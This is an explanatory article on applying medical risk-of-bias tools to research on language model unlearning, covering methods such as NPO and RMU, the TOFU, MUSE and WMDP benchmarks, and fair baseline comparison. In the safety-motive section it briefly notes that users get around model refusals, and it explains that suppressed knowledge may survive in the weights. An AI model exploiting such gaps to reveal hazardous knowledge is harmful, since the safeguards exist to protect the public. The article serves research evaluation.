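# Risk of bias in research on language model unlearning

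## What do unlearning papers claim, and what is a risk-of-bias assessment?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that knowledge might be one person's details, the text of a novel, or facts that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers have proposed many unlearning methods, and papers that introduce a new one usually report that it beats the older ones.

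Risk-of-bias assessment comes from medicine, where reviewers also face many published claims that something works. The reviewer answers a fixed set of mostly factual questions about how the researchers ran a study, then uses the answers to grade the risk that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting systematically pushed the result in one direction.

### Why make a model forget

Language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes repeat them. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the laws that drive unlearning research. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros on privacy grounds in 2024, but a court later overturned the decision, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues,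 2026), a survey of work up to August 2026. Copyright is a second motive for unlearning research. Several newspapers, including the New York Times, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles.

Safety is a separate motive for unlearning. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and users keep finding ways around refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without the hazardous knowledge is safer even when someone bypasses its refusals, because it has little dangerous information to reveal.

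A privacy claimant and a safety team may want different things from unlearning. Ren and colleagues sort methods by their intended result. Removal methods aim to take the knowledge out of the model's weights, while suppression methods aim to make the model behave as if the knowledge were gone, even if it remains in the weights.

### The two data sets and the reference model

Unlearning papers share a basic set-up, with a forget set of data or knowledge to remove and a retain set of data or knowledge that must survive. Deleting the forget set and training again from scratch on the rest would be sure to work, but for a modern language model this takes far too much compute to repeat for every removal request. Researchers therefore look for ways to change the existing model that use little compute and produce a model close to the retrained one.

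That ideal result is the retain-only model, a reference model trained in the same way as the original but never on the forget set. It appears in papers as the "retrained model", "retain model" or "oracle". In the notation of Xu and colleagues, let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $D_f$ the forget set and $D_r$ everything else. The original model has weights $\theta = A(D)$, and the retain-only model has weights $A(D_r)$. Unlearning is exact if its results follow the same probability distribution as the results of retraining, taken over all the random choices in training. Matching the retain-only model on a finite list of test questions is a much weaker condition. Nearly all work on language models settles for approximate unlearning, which Ren and colleagues define as a search for the output distribution $p_u$ with the smallest distance to the retain-only model's distribution,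 $p^*$.

Under this definition, a model that has unlearned a book should answer questions about it as a model never trained on the book would. That model still writes fluent sentences and guesses, sometimes correctly, so a model that answers every question about the book with noise has lost more than the definition requires.

### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and RMU appear often in unlearning papers, as new proposals in older ones and for comparison in later ones. Each method trains the finished model a little further. They differ in the loss, the number that training minimises. A model with weights $\theta$ assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes correct answers more probable.

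Gradient ascent flips the sign on the forget set:

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Minimising this makes the forget-set answers less and less probable. Because a logarithm has no lower bound, the loss falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so training has no natural place to stop. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the outcome catastrophic collapse. Forgetting improves briefly, then the model loses its general ability and produces gibberish. In the smallest task they ran, results peaked at the sixth training step and declined from then on.

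GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set to hold the rest of the model in place:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta) = L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. It is a hyperparameter, a setting the researcher chooses before training. The second term slows the damage, but the first term still has no lower bound.

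NPO, negative preference optimization, is Zhang and colleagues' repair of that first term. They took a standard method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers and kept only the worse ones, with the forget set in that role. Writing $\pi_0$ for the model before unlearning, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

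The added 1 inside the logarithm does the work, since the loss now cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_0^{\beta}},$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as an answer becomes improbable. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, $W$ is about 0.77 once an answer's probability has fallen a hundredfold and about 0.02 once it has fallen by a factor of $10^{20}$. (For a long answer that is less extreme than it looks, because the probability of the whole is a product over all its words.) Examples that the model has already forgotten therefore stop pushing. In a simplified setting, a logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves away from the starting model in proportion to the number of steps, and NPO only in proportion to its logarithm. As $\beta$ goes to zero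 NPO turns back into gradient ascent. In practice researchers usually add a retain term to NPO as well.

RMU, representation misdirection for unlearning, leaves the answer probabilities alone and works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network computes on the way to an answer. On hazardous text it pushes the activations towards a fixed random vector. On harmless text it holds them where they were:

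$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $h_0(x)$ is the same activation in the original model, $u$ is the random vector, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are hyperparameters. Li and colleagues first described a version named CUT, which pushed activations along a meaningful direction, the difference between the model's activations for a prompt calling it a novice at some topic and a prompt calling it an expert. The random vector later replaced this direction. Ren and colleagues classify methods by intention, with RMU as suppression and gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO as removal.

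### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of data, tasks and scores that researchers use to compare methods. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built a shared code framework covering TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, which they describe as the three most cited and used benchmarks for language model unlearning. The framework offers nine unlearning methods and 16 evaluation metrics through one interface, and comes with more than 450 released model checkpoints (saved copies of a model at one point in training).

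TOFU is the oldest of the three, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" of the field. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are fictional, no model can have been trained on them before. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then use an unlearning method to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors). They also fine-tune a second copy, the retain-only model, on just the remaining authors.

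Many later papers report TOFU's two main scores, forget quality and model utility. For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer, adjusted for length. A model that knows the answer has a ratio near zero. They then compare the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retain-only model using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of that test. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models, and Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Model utility is based on three measures (the probability of the right answer, word overlap with it, and a rescaled truth ratio),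 each computed on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so a single result near zero makes the whole score low.

MUSE uses real text. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, took BBC news articles published after August 2023 for one task and the Harry Potter novels for the other. In each case they chose a base model that had not seen the material, fine-tuned one copy on the forget and retain sets together and another on the retain set alone, so MUSE too has a retain-only model. They score an unlearned model on six criteria:

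- it should not reproduce the text word for word;
- it should not answer questions about the content;
- nobody should be able to detect that the text was in its training data;
- it should keep its ability on the retain set;
- it should cope with larger forget sets;
- it should cope with several removal requests in a row.

Their news results show why the reference model matters. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model before unlearning scored 63.9 on questions about the forget-set articles. The retain-only model, which had never read them, scored 33.1, presumably because some answers are guessable and the score gives partial credit for shared words. The model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 0.0, which would look like a success without the retain-only score for comparison. The same model also scored 0.0 on the retain set, where the retain-only model scored 55.0.

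The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests unlearning done for safety. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, by Dorna and colleagues' count, on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues had specialists write questions that come close to dangerous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive parts, and they withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. The unlearning method trains on related documents rather than the questions themselves, using scientific papers for biology and material from GitHub for cybersecurity. A good method should generalise from these documents to the questions.

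WMDP has no retain-only model. TOFU and MUSE train the knowledge into a model, so they can also train a second copy without it. WMDP tests publicly available models that picked up the knowledge in their original training, from documents that nobody has listed, and a true reference would mean repeating that training on a cleaned corpus. Researchers compare with blind guessing instead. Each question has four options, so an accuracy near 25% counts as success. On TOFU and on MUSE's privacy test, "forgot well" therefore means close to a model that never learned the material, while on WMDP it means close to chance. These standards can differ, because a model trained without any weapons material could still beat chance on some questions through general biology.

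### The anatomy of a claim

A typical paper's main claim includes a new method, the model it was tried on, a benchmark, one or more baselines (the methods or models the new one is compared with), a forgetting score and a utility score. Two of the examples here come from 2024. The third, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), introduces a method named UUE and tests it on WMDP. The last two examples measure utility with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

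| Part of the claim | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | NPO with a retain term | CUT, forerunner of RMU | UUE |
| Model | Llama-2-7B-chat | Zephyr-7B | Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B |
| Benchmark | TOFU, forgetting 10% | WMDP, biology and cyber | WMDP, biology and cyber |
| Baselines | Gradient ascent, GradDiff and others | LLMU, SCRUB and SSD | RMU |
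| Forgetting | Forget quality above 0.05, which no baseline reached | Biology accuracy down from 65.5% to 29.3%; best baseline 45.2% | Lower accuracy than RMU on both subjects |
| Utility | Model utility largely kept | MMLU down from 58.5% to 57.0% | MMLU slightly higher than RMU |

RMU moves between the second column and the third. Researchers introduce a method as the winner of one comparison, and it then loses as a baseline in others, so any unfairness in how they set up baselines carries over from one comparison to the next.

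A method can get a perfect forgetting score by wrecking the model and a perfect utility score by doing nothing, so a claim to be better on one score means little without the other. Even together, the two scores don't show how the experiment was run. Zhang and colleagues, for example, averaged their TOFU scores over five seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run) and plotted each method at the point in training where its forget quality peaked. Experimenters also have to choose the learning rate for each method and the number of settings to try. In most papers, the inventors of the new method make these choices.

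### What a systematic review does

Medicine has long had this problem. The people who test a treatment often hope it works, single trials disagree, and a doctor cannot read them all. A systematic review answers one question using all the relevant studies. The reviewers write down the question and their rules for including studies, preferably in a published plan. They then search several databases, check each study against the rules, extract the data, assess how trustworthy each study is, and put the findings together. Sometimes they can pool the numbers into one estimate, which is called meta-analysis.

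The appraisal step is where risk of bias comes in, and the word bias has a narrow sense there. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *RoB 2*, define it as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large randomised trial without any flaws would show. It is no accusation, and an honest team can produce a badly biased result. Nor does it cover every fault that a study can have. The neighbouring problems are easy to run together, starting with random error:

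$$\text{reported difference} = \text{true difference} + \text{bias} + \text{random error}$$

Random error has no consistent direction and shrinks as a study grows; averaging over $n$ independent training runs cuts its typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Bias is systematic, so adding runs does not reduce it. If a researcher tries fifty learning rates for a new unlearning method but copies the baseline's from an old paper, running a hundred seeds for each would give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity, because the measured difference would still include the effect of unequal tuning.

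Poor reporting limits what readers know about a study. If a paper omits how its authors chose the learning rates, the experiment may have been careful or careless. The omission is a reason for concern, sometimes a strong one, but the reviewer should record it as missing information. Sterne and colleagues make a related point about the word "quality", which they wanted reviewers to stop using in risk-of-bias assessments. Calculating in advance how many patients a trial needs is good practice, but failing to do so does not by itself bias the result.

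Applicability is how well a study's setting matches the reader's question. Even a flawless TOFU experiment shows only what happens to invented authors that a model learned about during brief fine-tuning, so a hospital that wants to remove a real patient from a model may learn little from it. More broadly, Xu and colleagues note that a deployed system often also keeps information outside the model, in search indexes, caches and stored conversations, so evidence that a model has forgotten something does not show that the system no longer holds it. Neither example involves bias, and reviewers who mark such studies down for bias obscure what is actually wrong with them.

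### How RoB 2 works

RoB 2 is the second version of a tool from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews in health care. The first version dates from 2008 and had over 40,000 citations by the time Sterne and colleagues revised it. It had also shown its weaknesses. Reviewers rated few trials as low risk, fell back on "unclear" a great deal, and agreed with one another only moderately. The revision answers this with more structure. It divides the ways in which a randomised trial can go wrong into five domains, and reviewers may neither skip one nor add a sixth. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Chapter 8*, of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, set them out:

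- The randomization process. Did chance decide who got which treatment, could anyone foresee the next assignment, and do the groups look suspiciously different at the start?
- Deviations from the intended interventions. Did patients or carers know who was getting what, did the experiment itself change the care they gave or received, and did the analysis keep patients in the groups to which chance had assigned them?
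- Missing outcome data. Do the researchers have results for nearly everyone, and if not, could the reason for a gap depend on how the patient fared?
- Measurement of the outcome. Was the measure suitable, was it the same in both groups, and could an assessor's knowledge of the treatment have coloured it?
- Selection of the reported result. Did the researchers fix their analysis plan before they saw the data, or might they have picked this number from several measurements or several analyses?

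Some of these plainly presuppose patients, and not all of them have a counterpart in a machine learning experiment.

Within each domain, the reviewer answers signalling questions, which are meant to be as factual as possible, with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. The "no information" answer distinguishes poor reporting from evidence of bias. Higgins and colleagues say reviewers should use it only when details are missing and they can't make a reasonable guess. For example, if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial for a regulator and the report omits a detail of the randomization, "probably yes" may still be fair. How to interpret "no information" also depends on the question. It means no sign of a problem when the question is about signs of a problem, but it raises concern when the question is about something any report should include, such as how many patients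 dropped out.

An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed grade for the domain: low risk of bias, some concerns, or high risk of bias. Reviewers can overrule it but must write down why, and they should support their answers with short quotations from the study where they can. They may also note the likely direction of the bias if they have a clear reason. The overall grade is generally the worst of the five domain grades. A single high-risk domain makes the result high risk, and some concerns in several domains can too. This is stricter than a points system, in which good grades in four domains could offset a high-risk grade in the fifth.

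A risk-of-bias grade applies to a single result, meaning one numerical estimate comparing two treatments on one outcome, and not to the whole trial or paper. Sterne and colleagues grade each result separately because several kinds of bias are specific to the outcome. For example, patients who know which drug they took may rate their own pain differently because of it, but knowing will hardly change whether they are alive a year later. One trial can therefore deserve a high-risk grade for pain and a low-risk grade for survival.

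This rule gives reviewers of unlearning papers a lot to assess. A comparison of NPO with GradDiff on forget quality, for one model and one TOFU task, would be one result. The same comparison on model utility would be another, and could have different faults. The main results table in Lee and colleagues rates eight methods on four criteria for two bodies of text, which gives 64 scores even before any comparison between methods. No reviewer will grade all of that, so someone has to choose which results to assess. Higgins and colleagues warn against choosing results based on the grades they are likely to get.

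## Which parts of the medical tools carry over to machine learning papers?

Cochrane built RoB 2 for experiments on patients, so a reviewer who uses it on an unlearning paper needs a counterpart for each part of a trial. Copies of a model correspond to the patients, unlearning methods to the treatments, and forgetting and utility scores to the outcomes. No published guideline appears to set out these correspondences for unlearning, so the ones below are reasoned from the medical definitions. Some fit well, but randomisation mostly does not apply, and RoB 2 does not cover the choice of what to compare a method with.

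### The five RoB 2 domains in an unlearning experiment

Randomisation protects a trial against confounding. If doctors tend to give a new drug to their healthier patients, the drug will look better than it is, because the patients' health affects both which treatment they get and how they fare afterwards. Assigning treatments at random prevents this, provided nobody can foresee the next assignment. Higgins and colleagues mention assignments kept in translucent envelopes, which staff can read against a bright light. Unlearning researchers don't need to randomise or hide assignments, because they can copy one checkpoint as often as they like and try a different method on each copy. The groups are then identical at the start, whereas randomisation would only make them similar on average.

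The remaining check is whether the starting models are the same. Researchers who take a baseline's score from an older paper may be comparing models that two teams fine-tuned separately, and part of the difference in their scores may come from the fine-tuning. Random seeds don't belong in this domain, because Higgins and colleagues tell reviewers to disregard imbalances that chance can explain. That includes a lucky seed, unless the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

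Deviations from the intended intervention happen after assignment. Patients who find out that they are in the comparison group may look for the new treatment elsewhere, and staff may watch the patients on the new drug more closely. Blinding the patient has no counterpart in machine learning, because a model has no expectations. Blinding the staff is still relevant, because researchers know which method is their own and may spend far more time debugging it than the baseline. This uneven debugging is similar to more frequent monitoring of the new-treatment group, which Higgins and colleagues count as a source of bias unless it is part of the treatment.

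The most obvious deviation in machine learning is a faulty or altered implementation. RoB 2 has a version of its deviations domain for reviewers who want to know the effect of following the treatment as the protocol describes it, and they check whether failures in delivering the treatment could have affected the outcome. For an unlearning method, the nearest thing to a protocol is the original paper and its code. NPO with a retain term and NPO without one are different interventions, even if a results table labels both "NPO", and a coding error in the loss creates a third. Original papers often leave details open. Trial protocols do too, so Higgins and colleagues advise reviewers to write down which changes they count as deviations.

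Outcome data go missing from a trial when patients withdraw, move away or die. This biases the result if patients' outcomes affect whether their data are missing. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a trial with results for 900 of its 1,000 patients. Of those 900, 18 (2%) died. If 20 of the other 100 also died, the true death rate was 3.8%, nearly double the observed rate, although only a tenth of the data were missing.

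Training runs go missing too, when they crash or the model collapses into gibberish and the researchers leave them out. A collapsed run is missing because its outcome was bad. If researchers run a method with ten seeds, and eight runs end with a model utility of 0.60 while two collapse to zero, the average is 0.60 over the eight surviving runs and 0.48 over all ten. The method then beats a steadier baseline at 0.55 only if the researchers exclude the two collapsed runs. They have less excuse for missing data than trialists do, because they can still score a collapsed model and repeat a crashed run.

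The questions about measurement carry over, except usually the concern that assessors know which treatment was given. Higgins and colleagues consider this knowledge unlikely to influence automated tests, and most unlearning scores are automated. A program computes forget quality or multiple-choice accuracy the same way for every method. The concern still applies when people or a language model rate the answers and can identify which method produced them.

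A bigger worry is that the measure may not suit its purpose. Higgins and colleagues cite portable glucose meters that may be unreliable below 3.1 mmol per litre and would therefore miss a difference in severe low blood sugar. Multiple-choice accuracy may have a similar limitation, because a model can score near chance either when it has lost the knowledge or when it no longer shows it. RoB 2 deals mainly with measurement errors that differ between groups, which can also occur in unlearning research. If one method removes knowledge and another suppresses it, a test of visible behaviour will overrate the second. An error of equal size for every method also matters more here than in most trials, because it would undermine the claim that the knowledge is gone even if it did not change the ranking of the methods. Xu and colleagues conclude from their survey that recovery tests, which check whether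 removed knowledge comes back, affect the outcomes that papers report.

RoB 2's questions about selection of the reported result apply to unlearning papers almost unchanged. Just as trialists may measure pain on several scales at several times and publish the most favourable number, unlearning researchers can choose among checkpoints, seeds, forget-set sizes and metrics. Machine learning papers seldom have the advance analysis plan that RoB 2 reviewers look for. For trials without an available plan, Higgins and colleagues suggest comparing the outcomes in the methods section with those in the results, and comparing different papers about the same trial. A reviewer of unlearning papers can at least make the first comparison.

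None of the five domains covers tuning on test data. Drug makers normally settle a drug's formula before the trial that tests it, but unlearning researchers may adjust a method dozens of times while watching the score they will report.

### Comparators and unpublished results

Cochrane's FAQ page for reviewers, *About Risk of Bias 2 (RoB 2)*, says the tool has no domain for researchers' affiliations because it deals with the mechanisms through which bias arises. A conflict of interest can work through those mechanisms, but it can also lead researchers to choose an inappropriate comparator or suppress a result, and Cochrane says RoB 2 covers neither. A separate tool for conflicts of interest, TACIT, is under development.

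The comparator gap matters less in medicine than in machine learning. Medical reviewers usually fix the comparison before they start, such as a drug against a placebo, and exclude trials that compare the drug with something else. In a method paper, the inventors choose the comparator, and their main claim depends on it. A claim to beat gradient ascent can be accurate but mean little, because gradient ascent easily wrecks a model. The problem arises when the abstract presents this as beating the best existing methods. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the baselines support the paper's claim.

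Finding the best existing method can be hard. *NIPS* (2018), a systematic review of whether machine learning papers demonstrate that their algorithms work, found that the field had no agreed definition of the leading algorithm for a given purpose. So when a paper cited no earlier benchmark to support its baseline, the reviewers struggled to classify it. They concluded that authors should have to justify their choice of baseline, since no reviewer can know every area well enough to do it for them.

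Grading individual papers, however strictly, cannot correct for results that were never written up. RoB 2 grades published results, and Higgins and colleagues leave wholly unreported ones to a separate assessment of the review's evidence as a whole. Method research may have many unreported results. People who propose a method practically have to show that it wins somewhere, as *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) observes, and a paper about a method that doesn't win is difficult to publish. The same white paper cites a survey of articles in seven leading computational science journals, which apparently found no paper that introduced a method and reached an unfavorable conclusion about it.

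### Earlier adaptations

Reviewers have already applied a medical risk-of-bias tool to studies that use machine learning. PROBAST, published in 2019, assesses studies of prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. Its 20 signalling questions fall into four domains: participants, predictors (the facts about a patient that go into the model), outcome and analysis. In *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) used it on 152 studies of clinical models built with machine learning. They made 152 assessments of newly developed models and 19 of tests on outside data, and rated 148 of the 171 (87%) at high risk of bias.

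The analysis domain was most often at high risk of bias, with 84% of the developed models rated high risk, compared with 24% for participants and 9% for predictors. In 56% of the models, the researchers had too few patients with the outcome for the number of predictors. In 41% they handled missing data badly, and in 39% they dealt improperly with overfitting, a model's tendency to fit the quirks of its training data.

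These results show that reviewers can apply medical criteria to machine learning on a large scale, but 87% of assessments ended in the same grade, which does little to help a reader choose among studies. The reviewers used a traditional rule of thumb for sample size, ten patients with the outcome per predictor. Andaur Navarro and colleagues noted that machine learning usually needs more patients than older techniques, so this threshold was probably too lenient. For 60% of the developed models, information was missing and the reviewers could not tell whether the researchers had evaluated performance appropriately. The reviewers also dropped a question that makes sense only for regression and suggested that machine learning might need new questions on data generation, feature selection and overfitting.

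Four years later, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated the tool through three rounds of surveys, with 95 to 144 respondents in each, and a consensus meeting. It kept the four domains and has 34 signalling questions, 16 on developing a model and 18 on evaluating it. Reviewers grade development for quality and evaluation for risk of bias. Development isn't graded for bias because a model still being built has no true performance from which an estimate could deviate. Moons and colleagues compare a model to a drug, which is manufactured once but tested many times. How well a model is made doesn't determine whether an evaluation of it is trustworthy.

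The evaluation part contains the checks on tuning that RoB 2 lacks. Reviewers check that the researchers did not judge a model only on the data used to build it, and that no test data leaked into its development. Comparisons complicate the split between development and evaluation. If researchers tune their own unlearning method badly, an honest test will give it a low score. But tuning the baseline badly distorts the difference they set out to measure, so it is a source of bias even though it happens during development.

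None of the 34 questions concerns the comparator, which comes up only in a preparatory step where reviewers define what they want to know. The rest of the tool also assumes a medical study. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (2026), a review that included simulations and reinforcement learning, found PROBAST unsuitable for much of its material. PROBAST assumes a defined set of predictors, a clinical outcome and a patient-by-patient analysis, and an unlearning experiment has none of these.

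Animal research is a closer precedent, because laboratory scientists, like machine learning researchers, control nearly everything that happens to their subjects. *SYRCLE's risk of bias tool for animal studies* (Hooijmans, Rovers and colleagues, 2014) adapted the first Cochrane tool for such experiments. Half of SYRCLE's ten items match Cochrane's, by the count in *Anti-Oxidative Effect of Pu-erh Tea in Animals Trails*, and the rest differ because animal experiments differ from clinical trials. One item, listed in *Effects of oral calcium on reproduction and postpartum health in cattle*, is random housing, which matters because a cage's position can affect its light and temperature. A machine learning counterpart would be the hardware, software versions and numerical precision of each run, which should be the same for every method. According to *A critical review of the methodology of ovine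 lumbar interbody fusion studies*, SYRCLE's designers advise against adding up the items into a score for each paper because the items differ in weight.

In 2026, two reviews introduced tools for machine learning itself. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, asked whether language models can replace specialised models for data such as graphs and time series. Rezaee argues that Cochrane's tool does not transfer to comparisons of learning systems, because it assumes a treatment-effect design, and offers six other domains under the name SRB-6:

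- an adequate baseline;
- equal access to information;
- equal budgets;
- control of contamination, meaning test material in the training data;
- a metric that tests what the paper claims;
- evidence from people other than the method's inventors.

Of the 258 ratings across 43 studies, 55% were "unclear". For budgets, the share was 86%. Rezaee worked alone, and "unclear" means only that the sources consulted did not contain enough information to decide, so these figures are weak evidence about the studies themselves.

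In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on routing, which means choosing which part of a model, or which of several models, should handle an input. They found no standard risk-of-bias tool for machine learning method papers, so they built one, RoB-Route. Its six domains are baselines, variability across runs, completeness of the reported outcomes, attribution of the gain to the routing itself, integrity of the test data, and reproducibility. Only baselines, outcome reporting and attribution count towards the overall grade. Under that rule, 38% of 2,184 comparisons were at high risk of bias and 51% at low risk, a more useful spread than PROBAST gave.

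Outcome reporting was graded high-risk more often than baselines were, 27% against 12%. Many of the papers with high-risk outcome reporting left out how much computation a method used, even though the method adds computation or claims to save it, much as an unlearning paper might report forgetting without utility. Only 25% of papers gave repeated runs, seeds or intervals, but leaving these out did not lower the overall grade, which is consistent with the distinction between bias and random error. The grades also call for caution because Mai and colleagues audited them on a sample of only 60 papers.

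### The engineering objection

An engineer might object to assessing machine learning papers for risk of bias at all, arguing that a method paper demonstrates that a new tool works, that readers can often run the code themselves, and that rival teams will soon expose a method that fails. Some of the benchmarking literature partly supports this view. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) treats comparisons in papers that introduce a method as informal and biased in its favour, and distinguishes them from neutral benchmark studies. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) calls for more neutral studies, in which the comparison is the main purpose and the researchers have no favourite. Perhaps the time reviewers would need to grade inventors' comparisons would be better used to run neutral ones.

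The objection holds for papers that claim only that something is possible. Zhang and colleagues' proof about how fast gradient ascent and NPO move away from the starting model needs no risk-of-bias grade, and Mai and colleagues marked 105 papers without an empirical comparison as "not applicable". But "A beats B" is a causal claim. It means that someone with a given model, forget set and computing budget would get a better score by using A instead of B. With $Y(A)$ and $Y(B)$ for the two scores, and higher scores better, the claim is

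$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y(A) - Y(B)\big] > 0,$$

where the average runs over seeds and everything except the method stays the same. Extra tuning or better retain data for A would break that condition. Randomised trials exist to solve this kind of problem, and machine learning researchers are better placed to solve it than doctors are. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it in the same week, so a trial has to estimate the difference from two groups of people. Unlearning researchers can observe both scores on copies of one model. Rezaee's premise that comparisons of learning systems lack a treatment-effect design therefore seems too strong, at least for unlearning.

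Calling inventors' comparisons informal also treats every paper as equally unreliable, even though some teams tune their baselines carefully and others copy old settings. Ignoring the new method and comparing only the baselines does not give a neutral result either. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* warns that the baselines have probably had less attention than they would get in a neutral study.

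*GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for literature reviews in software engineering, sensibly treats risk-of-bias assessment as essential for reviews meant to give recommendations, optional for rapid reviews, and unnecessary for reviews that only map a field. By this rule, a review meant to help companies choose a method for deleting personal data would need the assessment.

### The domains an adapted tool needs

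Four domains from RoB 2 can be used for unlearning papers. Its randomisation domain is reduced to a check on the starting models, which fits under the comparator domain. The separation of tuning from testing comes from PROBAST+AI, and the comparator domain comes from the two machine learning tools.

| Domain | What can go wrong in an unlearning paper | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparators | Weak or outdated baselines; different starting models; unequal tuning, retain data or compute | RoB-Route and SRB-6 |
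| Implementation | A baseline that departs from its published method or contains errors | RoB 2, deviations from the intended intervention |
| Tuning and testing | Settings or checkpoints chosen using the scores that the paper reports | PROBAST+AI, evaluation part |
| Missing runs | Averages that leave out crashed or collapsed runs | RoB 2, missing outcome data |
| Measurement | Scores that miss surviving knowledge or favour one kind of method | RoB 2, measurement; SRB-6 |
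| Reported result | The best of several metrics, seeds or tasks; forgetting without utility | RoB 2, selection of the reported result; RoB-Route |

Other concerns should be reported separately from the risk-of-bias grade. The number of seeds affects random error, the availability of code affects reproducibility, and the match between the benchmark and the reader's own problem affects applicability. Contamination of the utility tests would worry a reviewer using RoB-Route or SRB-6, but it probably matters less here. Copies of one model all had the same exposure to the test questions, so much of the effect should cancel out when methods are compared.

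SRB-6's domain for independent evidence is harder to carry over. A method's inventors have a stake in the result, which makes several of these faults more likely. But a stake is a cause of bias rather than a mechanism, and Cochrane left affiliation out of RoB 2 for this reason. Grading this domain would put every newly published method at high risk before the reviewer had read any experiments. Reviewers can instead record who ran the comparison and base the grade on how they ran it.

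## Are new methods compared with fair baselines?

A claim that a new unlearning method beats existing ones can be misleading if the researchers left out a strong baseline, ran a baseline with poor settings, or copied a baseline's score from a paper with a different set-up. Avoiding one of these faults does not rule out the others, and a reviewer needs different evidence to detect each.

### Missing competitors, poor settings and copied scores

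Whether a missing baseline matters depends on what the paper claims. *BalDRO* (2026) introduces a change to the training objective and applies it to three existing gradient-based methods, including NPO. It leaves out model-editing methods on the grounds that their approach is incompatible. This omission is reasonable for a claim that the change improves gradient-based unlearning. A claim to have the best way of removing a fact would also need a comparison with model editing, because a company that has to remove the fact can use either approach.

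Poorly tuned baselines are harder to notice than missing ones, because the results table still lists all the expected methods. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, matters a lot. If it is too low, the baseline barely changes the model, and if it is too high, the baseline ruins the model, so the new method looks better in both cases.

Scores copied from another paper may come from a different version of the method or a different starting model. Dorna and colleagues point out that the TOFU and MUSE teams implemented NPO with different formulas. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) trained MUSE's released model further on question-and-answer pairs before unlearning, and treated the retain-only model in a matching way. This may well be an improvement, but it means the scores are not comparable with those in the original MUSE paper. A reviewer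 who suspects copying can compare the two papers' scores for the model before unlearning. If these differ, the teams either started from different models or scored them differently.

### What each comparator rules out

An unlearning study can include several kinds of comparator, and each answers a different doubt about the result.

| Comparator | Doubt that it addresses |
|---|---|
| The untouched model | The scores might look this good without any unlearning |
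| The retain-only model | The method might have forgotten too little, or damaged the model more than forgetting requires |
| Further training on the retain set alone | Any extra training might have caused the same forgetting |
| Simple methods, properly tuned | Careful tuning of an old method might do as well as the new idea |
| Refusal training, prompts or filters | Hiding the answers might work as well and cost less |
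| Data filtering before training | Leaving the material out from the start might work better |

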